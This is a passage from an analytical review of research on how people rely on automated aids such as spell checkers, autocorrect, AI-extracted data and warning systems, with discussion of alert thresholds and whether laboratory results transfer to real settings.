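Wei and Nishimoto suggest that checkers may worsen the spelling of people who pay little attention to their mistakes, because these people accept corrections without learning the rule. However, they warn that their results don't prove cause and effect. Participants chose for themselves whether to use a checker, and poor spellers have more reason to use one. The analysis behind these averages leaves out the first test, although errors in it account for about two-thirds of the variation in the second.

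Another problem is that the awareness score rises when a person corrects errors in the second test, so people with high scores were bound to have fewer errors there. The score may also partly measure patience with a paid task. The low group clicked on only 19% of their errors, compared with 98% for the high group. The evidence that checker use matters more for one group than for the other is also borderline (p = .050).

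Of the 88 participants, 45 said they did not use spell-checking tools, although word processors usually have one switched on. The question may have separated people who think they need a checker from people who don't. To find out whether checkers weaken spelling, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use one or not, and test them over months.

### Trust in a text-editing aid

*Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement* (Zijlstra and Payne, 2025) measured trust, whereas the Pittsburgh researchers inferred it from behaviour. Participants made a series of judgements about language with advice from a fictional text-editing aid, which was more reliable for some groups than for others. Zijlstra and Payne then calculated each participant's *acceptance bias*, a version of the cutoff from signal detection theory. It measures how ready a person is to accept the aid's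 advice, separately from how well they tell good advice from bad. This bias is not necessarily a fault, since a more reliable aid deserves readier acceptance.

Acceptance bias differed between the groups with more and less reliable aids, so people did respond to the quality of the advice. The bias also depended on how much they had trusted similar systems before the task. Relying on prior trust is reasonable when a person knows nothing else about a new tool, but it should count for less as the tool builds up a record. The published summary does not give the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell from it whether people adjusted too little or too much.

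Participants' belief in their own ability had no detectable effect on whether they accepted suggestions. This is compatible with the Pittsburgh result, because people's belief in their writing ability can differ from their actual ability. It counts against the simple explanation that people rely on a checker because they feel unsure of themselves.

Zijlstra and Payne also asked participants how confident they were. Participants were generally overconfident, though more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With the more reliable aid, they felt surer when they accepted its advice than when they rejected it. That is partly justified for a good aid, but it may also mean that a writer who accepts a wrong suggestion is more certain than one who made the same mistake alone, and has less reason to recheck it.

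### When rejecting a suggestion takes work

Ignoring a spelling checker's underline takes no effort. Other tools make disagreeing more work, for instance by requiring people to enter the right answer before they can reject the proposed one. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, reports both a harm and a possible benefit of this extra effort. Its experiment, with 2,784 participants, is the one the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites on this point.

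Each participant looked at ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse-gas figure, described as extracted by an AI, which the participant had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. They randomly assigned some participants to also type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.

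People who had to type a correction let more wrong figures stand, which is the finding that summaries of the study repeat, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, attitudes and time on the task. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject a suggestion without making them much worse at telling right from wrong.

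Beck and colleagues attribute the result to people avoiding effort. That is a plausible explanation for why people left wrong figures uncorrected, but the drop in wrongful rejections could have another cause. To supply the right figure, people had to find it in the table, and they may then have discovered that the suggestion was correct. If so, the typing requirement discouraged checking in some cases and forced it in others, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

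Requiring people to correct the suggestions they reject may do harm, depending on how often the tool is wrong and how serious each mistake is. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, far more than anyone would tolerate in a working tool. With a tool that errs once in fifty items, people have many more chances to reject something correct, so some reluctance to reject suggestions could raise accuracy. The same reluctance would do harm wherever one wrong figure does more damage than many needless corrections. Beck and colleagues propose having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves work by agreeing.

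How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its kind. They caught 82% of figures that the researchers had garbled, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Most trusted their own mistaken reading over the AI's suggestion, so the 31% catch rate doesn't necessarily reflect blind trust in the AI.

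Everyone in the experiment received suggestions, so it can show overreliance, and how this varied with the task and the person, but not automation bias. The best predictor of overreliance was attitude to AI and automation, which about 1,200 of the participants had answered six questions about a week earlier. Those with a favourable view let more wrong figures stand, while sceptics were more accurate overall despite rejecting more figures that were right. The sceptics' advantage, too, arose partly because most suggestions in the task were wrong. With a better tool, their needless rejections would reduce their accuracy more.

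### How reliance forms

Many accounts of how people come to rely on a tool start with the effort it saves. A checker takes over part of the proofreading, people notice that their text still comes out well, and they put in less work. Researchers have measured parts of this. Poor spellers reported less effort with a checker, and having to type a correction made people reject fewer suggestions. The errors writers leave suggest that they then read unmarked text less closely, but confirming this would take recordings of where they look or how long they linger. The annotation study did record time, and participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. Practice could explain the drop, and the first three tables, which were the same for everyone, may have been slower to read.

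Writers can see a checker's false alarms on the screen, but they learn of its misses only if a reader complains or they happen to find them later. Someone who worked through the Pittsburgh letter would see ten underlines and might work out that half of them were wrong. The five unmarked errors would look like correct text, so the checker would seem to have missed nothing. The Pittsburgh researchers make the same argument but did not test it, which would require telling some writers about the misses and not telling others.

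Laboratory experiments can easily hide this effect. When participants get feedback after every trial, as in the digit-grid experiment, they learn of misses that an ordinary writer would never discover. People are therefore likely to rely on silence more in everyday use than in the laboratory, given an equally good tool. False alarms may have the opposite effect. In the experiments with gauges and digit grids, they also made people rely less on silence, and a writer annoyed by mistaken underlines might likewise start to read the rest more carefully. None of the spelling studies shows which influence is stronger.

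Early experience is the only part of the account that researchers have tested by experiment, and their results conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, the first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how the two groups treated the next seven.

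Three examples may be too few to change the beliefs people bring with them, which would fit the role of prior trust in Zijlstra and Payne's experiment. Or participants may have judged each table on its own. A simpler possibility is that some participants didn't notice the errors. Beck and colleagues describe no feedback after each table, and a person who fails to recognise three wrong figures has had no bad experience to learn from.

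Autocorrect is a good place to look for habitual reliance, because it replaces a word without the writer's approval. In *Tools That Teach Too*, Fleming (2019) calls it passive, in contrast to an interactive checker, which lets the writer choose. Fleming's experiments compare how well people learn to spell with each kind of tool, not how much they rely on it. Kneifel, Spaeth and Stuerzlinger (2022) address reliance in a small study, *Effects of Personality Type on Trust in Autocorrect and Preferences*. They asked 22 people about autocorrect on their phones and watched them type. Eighteen had it switched on. Of these, eight trusted it, seven did not, and three were neutral.

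So people can go on using a tool they distrust, and what looks like habit may often be a default setting that nobody has changed. In informal conversations afterwards, some participants told the researchers that they did not care about typing faster, did not know they could turn autocorrect off, or had trouble finding the setting. Autocorrect may also intervene too rarely for people to bother turning it off. In one study of everyday typing that Kneifel and colleagues cite, it accounted for only 0.6% of typing events.

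People can leave a tool on and still overrule it, however. All the participants corrected autocorrect's mistakes when they saw them, although the researchers suspect that having an observer in the room encouraged this. A tool that people distrust can also be useful. In another study, with 37,370 volunteers, people who used autocorrect typed faster, though this too was a correlation.

None of these studies followed the same writers long enough to show whether using a tool for months makes them less careful. The evidence on newer AI writing tools is equally short-term. Wei and Nishimoto cite research in which AI grammar tools improved people's texts without improving their grasp of the underlying rules. Beck and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Wu and colleagues that comes closer to showing an after-effect. Working with generative AI improved people's immediate performance, but they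 were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Boredom could make people careless about errors or quicker to turn the tool on again, but a study would have to test that.

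## Experiments that change the tool's settings

The Pittsburgh researchers could switch Word's checker on or off, but they could not change how readily it underlined a word. Gadala and colleagues instead used a simulated checker and chose which words it highlighted at each of two settings. They tested whether the better setting depends on who is editing and how hard the text is. The experiment began as a chapter of Gadala's doctoral thesis.

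### Two settings with the same number of mistakes

Each of the 47 participants edited four passages, one easy and one difficult at each of the two settings, sensitive and specific. The researchers presented the settings as two different spell checkers and warned participants that the software made mistakes of both kinds. The checker highlighted words in red but suggested no replacements, so participants had to supply the right spelling themselves. They had six minutes for each easy passage and nine for each difficult one.

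The misspellings were plausible, such as "disbeleive", rather than typing slips. Difficult passages contained more words that follow rare patterns, like "bourgeois", or that depend on a convention, like the doubled consonant in "thinned". The checker made more mistakes on difficult passages than on easy ones, but the number did not differ between the two settings.

| Passage and setting | Checker's misses | Checker's false alarms | Total | Average errors people left |
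|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, sensitive | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6.79 |
| Easy, specific | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7.47 |
| Difficult, sensitive | 0 | 12 | 12 | 11.6 |
| Difficult, specific | 7 | 5 | 12 | 12.0 |

The averages in the last column hardly differ between settings, but they combine people whom the settings affected differently. Gadala and colleagues divided participants into stronger and weaker editors by the total number of errors each had left. On easy text, the 22 stronger editors left 30% fewer errors at the sensitive setting than at the specific one, while the weaker editors did better at the specific setting. On difficult text, the weaker editors did better at the sensitive setting, and the stronger ones did about equally well at both.

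The stronger editors left about 28 errors each across all four passages, so 30% on an easy passage is probably about two errors. That is a useful gain from a settings change that doesn't make the checker more accurate.

The result on easy text fits the Pittsburgh letter, where errors that Word left unmarked hurt stronger writers most. A sensitive setting with no misses avoids that harm. But the specific setting also had seven misses on difficult text, yet stronger editors did no worse with it there than with the sensitive setting. After seeing the results, Gadala and colleagues suggested that some words were too hard for even these editors to judge, with or without a correct highlight.

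Another explanation is the kind of error the checker missed. At the specific setting, it missed five of the seven homophones or similar confusions, such as "there" for "their", in each passage. These made up five of its six misses on easy text and five of its seven on difficult text. At the sensitive setting, it caught them all. The experiment therefore largely compared a checker that catches homophone errors with one that mostly doesn't. A real tool with a higher threshold might spread its additional misses more evenly across all kinds of error, and stronger editors might then lose less.

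### What people did with the highlights

The checker had highlighted most of the misspellings that people left, so following it where it was wrong does not explain them. The four passages contained 60 misspellings, and an average participant left about 30. The checker had missed only 13, so at least 17 of those left must have been highlighted in red. Participants may have run out of time, not known the right spelling, or decided that the highlight was a mistake.

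False alarms did less damage. The checker raised 29 across the four passages, and the average participant changed about seven correct words to misspellings.

People who did well in the dictation test corrected more misspellings than the rest but wrongly changed about as many correct words (7.3 against 7.6). In Pittsburgh, too, people with higher verbal ability were no less likely to be misled by false alarms. Good spellers may know how to write a word but still change it when the tool marks it as wrong.

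### How far to trust the result

Gadala and colleagues ran eight tests of whether ability and threshold interact, using two levels of difficulty, two measures of ability and two ways of counting errors. Only the test for editing ability on easy text was significant (p = .040). The other seven p-values ranged from .098 to .536. If the threshold made no difference to anyone and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The tests overlap, so the chance is lower than that, but a single p-value of .040 among eight is still weak evidence of an interaction.

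The measure of ability could also make chance differences look like an effect of skill. A person's editing score was the sum of the errors they left in all four passages, including the ones the researchers then compared. Suppose both settings suited everyone equally, but scores at the sensitive setting varied more by chance. Someone who happened to do badly at that setting would have a high error total, so they would count as a weak editor and also appear to be harmed by the setting. Someone who happened to do well would appear to be a strong editor who gained from it.

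The scores varied in the way that would produce this effect. On easy text, they varied more at the sensitive setting, with a standard deviation of 3.13 errors compared with 2.58. On difficult text, where weaker editors seemed to gain from the sensitive setting, they varied less (4.10 compared with 4.50). A score that includes the outcome can't show whether this difference in spread arose by chance or because a sensitive setting helps some people and hinders others. The dictation test score doesn't include the outcome, and when it was used instead, the same interaction was not significant (p = .098).

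The second hypothesis, that the effect of ability on the best threshold changes with the difficulty of the text, has better support. Three of the four tests were significant, two of them using the dictation score, and the fourth narrowly missed (p = .052). However, all four used the same people and passages, so they are little more than one result analysed in different ways. The researchers also had not predicted a direction. Their theory held that the direction would depend on how many words of each difficulty a passage contained and on who took part, so a reversal either way would have supported it.

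The study has other limitations. English was not the first language of 45% of the participants, and dictation scores differed between native and non-native speakers, so "ability" may partly mean familiarity with English. The work appeared as a technical report, which usually gets no outside review. Gadala and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that adjustable thresholds can reduce automation bias, but as they define the term, showing this would require a comparison with unaided editing, and nobody edited a passage without the checker.

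The missing comparison matters most for difficult text, where both settings could have been worse than no checker. The checker was right about only 26 of the 38 words the researchers had selected, or 68%. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research suggesting that below about 75% reliability, people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

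The experiment makes it plausible that no single threshold suits every writer and every text. It doesn't show which setting a software company should give to which users, and Gadala and colleagues say that each kind of tool needs its own tests before anyone draws up rules for choosing settings.

### Warnings in a driving simulator

In *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds*, Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues (2000) tested the firmer prediction that the best threshold for a tool alone is not the best for the tool and its user together. Drivers in a simulator earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the gap was probably too small. The researchers compared three thresholds. The first was so high that the system never gave a warning. The second, calculated for driver and system together, led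 to some misses but no false alarms. The third, calculated for the system alone, led to no misses but frequent false alarms.

Drivers did best with the second threshold. They also did better with the third threshold than without warnings, although four of the ten sometimes ignored its warnings and made risky attempts to overtake, possibly because of earlier false alarms.

These drivers did better with a few misses than with many false alarms, whereas the stronger editors did better on easy text with no misses. The experiments differ in too many ways for these results to contradict each other. When a tool gives no false alarms, every warning is worth obeying, and neither of Gadala's settings offered that. The researchers in the driving experiment also deliberately kept perception out of the task and studied only the decision. Ten drivers is a small sample, but the theory predicted in advance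 which threshold should work better.

### Do people know which setting suits them?

If the best threshold varies between people, letting each person choose may not give them the one that suits them best. Gadala and colleagues asked participants which of the two "spell checkers" they preferred. Among the 35 who had a preference, the number who chose the one that had served them better did not differ significantly from the number who chose the other (p = .23). Stronger spellers did not choose better than weaker ones, nor did people for whom the setting made a large difference choose better than those for whom it made little.

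With 35 answers, the test could easily have failed to detect a modest ability to choose well. The question was also harder than it sounds, because participants had seen each checker on just two passages and gave their opinion without knowing how many errors they had left in the text. They stated a preference afterwards and never had to choose a setting.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, had people set the threshold themselves. In the first of two experiments, 72 engineering students played quality inspectors and decided whether to produce each product, using only a red or green light that indicated whether it was faulty. They chose the light's threshold by moving a line along a bar, and could change it after every ten products.

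The students always knew how common faults were, either 15% or 85%, and how many points they would lose for each type of mistake. In some batches they lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others these were reversed. One group received no further information. A second group could see the sensitivity and specificity that each position on the bar would give, and a third could see the share of red and green lights that would be right.

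On average, every group moved the threshold in the right direction, raising it when faults were rare or false alarms carried a large penalty. How far they moved it depended on what they could see. The table compares the students' average thresholds with the best ones. Each threshold is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence must be to trigger a red light.

| Change in the task | Best response | Group shown sensitivity and specificity | Group shown how often lights are right |
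|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fall from 85% to 15% | Raise threshold 32-fold | About 3-fold | About 38-fold |
| False alarms become the costlier error | Raise threshold 5.8-fold | About 2-fold | About 1.2-fold |

Students who saw how often the lights would be right responded almost perfectly to prevalence but nearly ignored the costs. Those who saw sensitivity and specificity responded to both, but far too weakly. In a second experiment with 57 students, Botzer and colleagues changed either the prevalence or the costs, and either change lowered the best threshold by the same amount. Again, the students who saw how often the lights would be right moved their thresholds much further when the prevalence changed than when the costs did.

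When asked how they had decided, many students in the second experiment said they looked for a position where one of the percentages on the screen was about 95% and the other about 85%. This rule works reasonably well when both kinds of item are fairly common, but it doesn't allow for the possibility that a good threshold will produce mostly wrong alerts.

Botzer and colleagues point out that where problems are very rare, the same rule would lead to extremely high thresholds and very few detections. For example, a tool with a d′ of 2.6 can reach 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If prevalence is 0.6% and a user insists that at least 80% of alerts be right, the threshold must be so high that the tool misses about four problems in five. Nobody in these experiments faced such a low prevalence, so whether people would do this is unknown. If they would, users whose choices seemed sensible in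 the laboratory could make a screening tool nearly useless.

The students' scores show that they had difficulty with more than thresholds. They had no other information about the product, so they should always have followed the light, but in the first experiment they overruled it on 5% to 10% of products, most often when it showed the less likely outcome.

### How much a wrong threshold costs

A wrong setting doesn't always do much harm. Botzer and colleagues summarise a 1998 experiment in which Lehto and others let participants adjust the threshold in a detection task. Participants moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet they performed almost as well as those whose system set the best threshold automatically.

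One possible reason is that the total harm from errors changes slowly near the best threshold. Suppose a tool with a d′ of 2.6 checks 1,000 items by itself, 200 of them are problems, and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The best setting gives 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and its errors are equivalent to 160 false alarms. Moving to 95% sensitivity and 82% specificity halves the misses but nearly doubles the false alarms, which raises the total to 184. An equal move in the other direction also gives 184. Either move adds only 15% to the total harm, although the user will notice a very different number of alerts.

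Users can sometimes choose more than a tool's threshold. Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002), in *Influence of user participation on DSS use and decision accuracy*, studied two versions of forecasting software. One let people change the look of the screen and choose among several forecasting models, while the other gave them much less control. People were much more satisfied with the forecasts from the version that gave them more control. But in about half the cases they picked a poor model, and their final forecasts were slightly less accurate overall.

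People who picked a model close to the best one did far better than users of the fixed version. This comparison mixes the benefit of choosing with the chooser's skill, because people who recognise a good model probably know more about forecasting to begin with. The greater satisfaction is easier to interpret, and it is a reason to be wary of judging adjustable settings by asking users whether they like them.

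### Evidence in favour of letting users choose

Wiczorek and Zirk (2019), in *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In a simulated computer security task, some participants used a warning system with a fixed low threshold, as is common in security software, while others could choose the threshold. Those who could choose trusted the system more, reported a lower workload, followed its warnings more often and performed better.

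The experiment is evidence against a fixed low threshold, but it is weaker evidence that choosing the threshold helps. Participants tended to prefer high thresholds, which produce fewer false alarms, and fewer false alarms could have raised trust, compliance and performance even if the researchers had imposed the high threshold. Separating the effect of choosing from the effect of a higher threshold would take a third group, in which each person received a threshold that someone else had chosen.

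People who were more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds. That is reasonable if the risk is their own, but an office employee who chooses fewer warnings also chooses how much risk their colleagues run. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-related uses, such as computer security.

All these experiments made choosing a setting part of the task. Ordinary users may never look for the setting, like the autocorrect users who did not know they could turn it off. Botzer and colleagues excluded three of their 72 students as uninvolved. These students had typically pushed the threshold to one end of the bar and left it there for a whole batch. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people choose, but it makes users look more active than they are. If someone never opens the settings, the vendor's default determines how often the tool makes suggestions,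 just as it would in a pre-configured tool.

### Why the right setting is hard to find

Users who do want to set a threshold well face two obstacles, according to Meyer and Sheridan (2017) in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*. The correct setting is hard to work out, especially because users react strongly to false alarms, and the information needed to calculate it is hard to collect.

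The second obstacle grows as problems become rarer. At a prevalence of 0.6%, the user of a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity gets about 165 false alarms for each miss, and may never find out about the miss. Anyone who judged this tool by experience would want to raise the threshold, whether or not that was wise. More diligence would hardly help, because the user has no way to collect the missing information. The poor choices in the experiments therefore look less like carelessness. This also suggests that users at work may choose worse than Botzer's students, who received the probabilities and costs in writing and learned after every product whether they had been right.

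In many jobs, the person using the tool also influences how often problems occur. A good driver gets into fewer dangerous situations, and a good machine operator has fewer faults. Meyer and Bitan's *Why better operators receive worse warnings* (2002) showed in a process control experiment that this makes alerts from the same warning system less informative for better operators.

The cause is the lower prevalence of trouble. If the tool has 90% sensitivity and specificity, 69% of its alerts are right for a novice whose actions lead to trouble 20% of the time, but only about 16% are right for an expert whose actions lead to trouble 2% of the time. The expert will dismiss most alerts, and an observer could easily mistake this for overconfidence.

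The same effect could reverse the spelling result in everyday use. Gadala and colleagues gave everyone the same passages, which contained 13 or 17 misspellings. Good spellers make fewer mistakes in their own letters, so a larger share of the underlines they see there are false alarms. A sensitive setting might then annoy the good spellers it helped in the experiment. Choosing the threshold by spelling ability would require knowing whether someone is correcting their own text or another person's.

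A tool could also adjust its own settings. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds and setting them automatically where possible. Gadala and colleagues mention a proposal by Meyer and Sheridan that alarms in newborn intensive care change their thresholds as a baby gains weight. The difficulty of a decision and the skill of the person making it are much harder to measure than a baby's weight. Even with automatic adjustment, someone still has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

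### How forcefully a tool presents its alerts

Tools with the same threshold can differ in how they show their results. Some interrupt the user, while others wait until the user asks. They may show a plain mark, or add a colour or number to indicate the confidence level.

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, tested a tool that showed a prompt only when the user clicked on a suspicious spot. In each of two experiments, just over 40 volunteers without medical expertise searched artificial images resembling breast tissue for clusters of tiny calcium specks, which can be a sign of cancer. If the tool had a prompt for the spot they clicked, a circle appeared with a confidence score from 1 to 100, coloured from yellow for low scores to red for high ones. The tool had prompts for 90% of the clusters and an average of two false prompts per image.

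The tool made no significant difference to how well volunteers searched. They found 67.3% of the clusters without it and 65.7% with it, and placed about as many wrong marks either way. They usually agreed with the prompts they uncovered, marking the spot for 93% of true prompts and 71% of false ones. But the tool showed a prompt only when a volunteer checked that spot, so it couldn't draw attention to places they hadn't thought to check, and the typical volunteer uncovered only 15 of the 36 true prompts.

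The absence of a prompt influenced volunteers even more than a prompt did. When they clicked on a spot and no prompt appeared, they typically marked it only about 1% of the time. Because the tool showed prompts for nine clusters in ten, leaving unprompted spots unmarked was usually right. But a volunteer who correctly suspected one of the unprompted clusters would probably leave it unmarked too.

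Volunteers were also more likely to act on a prompt with a higher confidence score, whether the prompt was true or false. For true prompts, the score reflected how easily people in an earlier study had found that cluster, so volunteers might have marked the high-scoring ones anyway. For false prompts, Du-Crow and colleagues had assigned scores at random from the same range. A higher score on these prompts was no evidence of a real cluster, but it still influenced volunteers. They had no way of knowing the scores were random, and trusting a confidence score is reasonable if the vendor has calibrated it.

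In the second experiment, the researchers added a score from 1 to 10 for each whole image, meant to show how likely it was to contain a cluster. Volunteers spent longer on images with high scores. They placed at least a third more wrong marks on images that scored above 7 than on the same images without a score, while low scores mostly reduced wrong marks. Volunteers did not find significantly more clusters overall. In terms of signal detection theory, the score seems to have raised or lowered people's cutoff for marking a cluster without making them better at telling clusters from background.

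But graded displays can help. Du-Crow and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Cunningham and others in which non-experts found more clusters of coloured dots when the colour of the tool's marks showed how probable a target was than when all marks looked the same. And in earlier studies with radiologists, tools that showed prompts on request did improve performance. Du-Crow and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers in Manchester may have been less motivated than doctors looking for cancer. The volunteers also lacked a radiologist's training in where to click.

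## Reasons to expect transfer and reasons to doubt it

Experiments with spelling passages, driving games and artificial breast images can help a hospital only if people respond to alerts in the experiments roughly as they would at work. Gadala and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. Once a person suspects that something is wrong, the rest of the job is much the same in every alerting task, although recognising a misspelled word is very different from recognising a tumour and may use different parts of the brain. The person must weigh the strength of their own impression against what the tool did, how often it has been wrong before, and what counts as good performance. If people do this in similar ways across tasks, a mechanism found with spell checkers is a sensible first guess for other tools.

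There is some evidence for transfer. In the Pittsburgh experiment, stronger writers missed more of the errors that Word left unmarked. Gadala and colleagues point out that skilled readers of breast X-rays were also more likely to miss cancers that the computer had not marked, while less skilled readers were affected less. The similarity is encouraging, but the researchers already knew both results when they made the argument. Predicting a pattern in a new field before anyone had looked for it would be a stronger test.

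Gadala and colleagues also qualify their argument by noting that several mechanisms operate at once and can have opposite effects, so someone has to measure the combined effect for each tool. A false mark on an X-ray can distract a reader from a tumour elsewhere or lead them to discount the next mark. But if the marked spot resembles a tumour, the mark can help the reader understand what the tool reacts to. In cars, occasional false alarms may give drivers useful practice in responding to warnings.

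In their collision-warning example, the best setting for novice drivers depends on whether overlooking hazards does more harm than braking hard at false alarms. Suppose that over a year the sensitive setting alerts a novice to two more hazards that they would have overlooked, but also raises 100 more false alarms. If the novice brakes dangerously at one false alarm in 100, the sensitive setting prevents two dangerous situations and creates one. If they do so at one in 25, it still prevents two but creates four. Two designers could agree on every mechanism and still recommend opposite settings because they disagree about the fraction of false alarms at which novices brake dangerously. A spelling experiment can't measure that fraction because it involves no driving.

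### Four claims that may or may not transfer

An experiment on alerts can support several claims, and some need much more than others to hold in a new setting.

| Claim | Example from the spelling experiments | What it needs in order to hold elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| An effect exists | Some writers leave an error because the checker did not underline it | The same mechanism operates |
| It has a certain direction | Stronger writers lose more from this than weaker ones | Nothing in the new setting reverses it |
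| It has a certain size | Stronger editors left 30% fewer errors on easy text at the sensitive setting | Similar people, items and tool errors |
| One setting is best | Stronger editors should use the sensitive setting on easy text | All of the above, and a similar balance of costs |

The checker's best setting can change even if people behave identically. On easy text, the simulated checker had no misses and nine false alarms at the sensitive setting, and six misses and three false alarms at the specific one. If a user accepts everything the checker does, its errors become the user's own, and the total harm is the number of misses times the harm of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the harm of a false alarm.

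| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 9 | 9 |
| A miss costs ten times as much | 9 | 63 |
| A false alarm costs three times as much | 27 | 15 |

The specific setting produces six fewer false alarms than the sensitive one but six more misses, so which setting is better depends on which error does more harm. A newspaper and a cancer clinic could therefore need different settings even if their tools and users were identical.

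Gadala and colleagues measured performance by adding the misspellings people left to the correct words they spoiled, which treats both errors as equally bad and is reasonable for spelling. But they break the total down by ability, not by setting, so a clinic that considers a missed error ten times as bad as a spoiled correct answer can't work out which setting served people better.

The better setting also depends on how common real problems are. About a third of the words the researchers selected for the easy passages were misspelled. If the same tool checked 1,000 items with only six real problems, the sensitive setting would avoid about three misses but raise about 240 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss did at least 86 times as much harm as a false alarm.

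### The debate about laboratory experiments

Economists have had a similar argument about their own experiments. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, name five factors that can make people behave differently in a laboratory: moral considerations, how closely others watch them, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. In one example, experienced sports card dealers in a laboratory gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. At a card show, where they did not know anyone was studying them, dealers did this only when buyers could verify the quality and might come back.

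Levitt and List expect their criticism to matter most for decisions with a strong moral side, and spotting a misspelling has almost none. But being watched probably affects effort much as it affects generosity. Participants who know that a researcher will count their errors may read more carefully than employees whose letters nobody checks. If so, laboratory studies underestimate how often people working unsupervised assume that text is correct when a tool flags nothing.

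*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) describes a reply by the economist Colin Camerer, who argues that these factors affect behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them when they need to. He also thinks that an experiment must resemble the outside world if it is meant to guide a policy, but not if it is meant to test a general principle. By this standard, the threshold experiment could test whether the best setting can depend on the user and the text without resembling a clinic, but it would need to resemble one if someone used it to choose a clinic's setting.

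Kessler and Vesterlund reply that a general principle should hold outside the laboratory too. But they argue that most experiments aim to find the direction of an effect rather than its size, and that both sides largely agree that directions carry over. Directions carry over under weaker conditions than sizes, since it is enough that more of the cause always pushes the result the same way and that no other difference between the settings reverses it. A size carries over if the effect is proportional to its cause and does not depend on anything else that differs between the settings.

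Alerting thresholds don't meet even the weaker conditions. Raising a very low threshold can help because it removes many false alarms and adds few misses, but raising it further eventually does harm. A higher threshold could therefore reduce errors in a laboratory and increase them in a hospital because the two started from different thresholds. The threshold experiment also reported that the better setting changed with the user and the difficulty of the text. If that is right, it is a reason not to copy a setting from one place to another. The claim that more false alarms make people less willing to act on alerts is more likely to transfer, because the effect probably has the same direction whatever the starting point.

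Kessler and Vesterlund describe two cases in which laboratory and field results pointed in opposite directions. One involves all-pay auctions, in which even losing bidders pay. These auctions raised more money for charity than other methods in laboratory experiments but less in field studies, because many potential donors did not bid. The laboratory researchers had assumed that everyone would take part. Experiments with alerting tools usually rest on a similar assumption, since participants use the tool for the whole session. A very sensitive setting might do well under those conditions but badly in an office where people can turn the tool off.

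The other case concerned Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone bids. These auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in the field. The price fell by up to 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, compared with about 5% a day in the field. Researchers later reproduced both results in a laboratory by changing only the speed. Research on alerts could usefully take the same approach. An experimenter could repeat the spelling task with mostly false underlines, or let participants turn the checker off, and see whether the results changed.

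Kessler and Vesterlund also argue that an effect absent from a controlled laboratory is unlikely to appear in a more complicated setting. This argument is less convincing for reliance on tools, because an hour-long experiment can't detect an effect that takes months of use to develop. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, conclude that the evidence does not yet support strong claims about transfer, and call for more field experiments that connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

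### When the experiment changes the task

Researchers sometimes replace a decision with a *proxy task*, a simpler exercise that they hope will give the same results. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, using photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. In the proxy task, 183 online workers knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, other workers answered the question themselves, most of them with the AI's help.

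The AI's explanations were either photographs of similar meals or lists of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Explanation that more people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
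| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

From the proxy task alone, a designer would have expected people to prefer the version that showed similar meals, and would have seen no difference in accuracy. Asking users of the actual system which version they trusted would have led the designer to choose the one that showed ingredients, which made people more likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

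Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention. People who must predict the AI's answer have to study its explanations, so they like the easier kind, whereas people making their own decision can skip the explanations and accept the answer. When 11 volunteers did the actual task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but this small group, mostly graduate students, may simply have differed from the online workers.

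The researchers repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. However, the reversal was in people's opinions, and the average trust ratings differed by less than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The experiments also did not directly test the effect of stakes, because the actual task was as harmless as the proxy.

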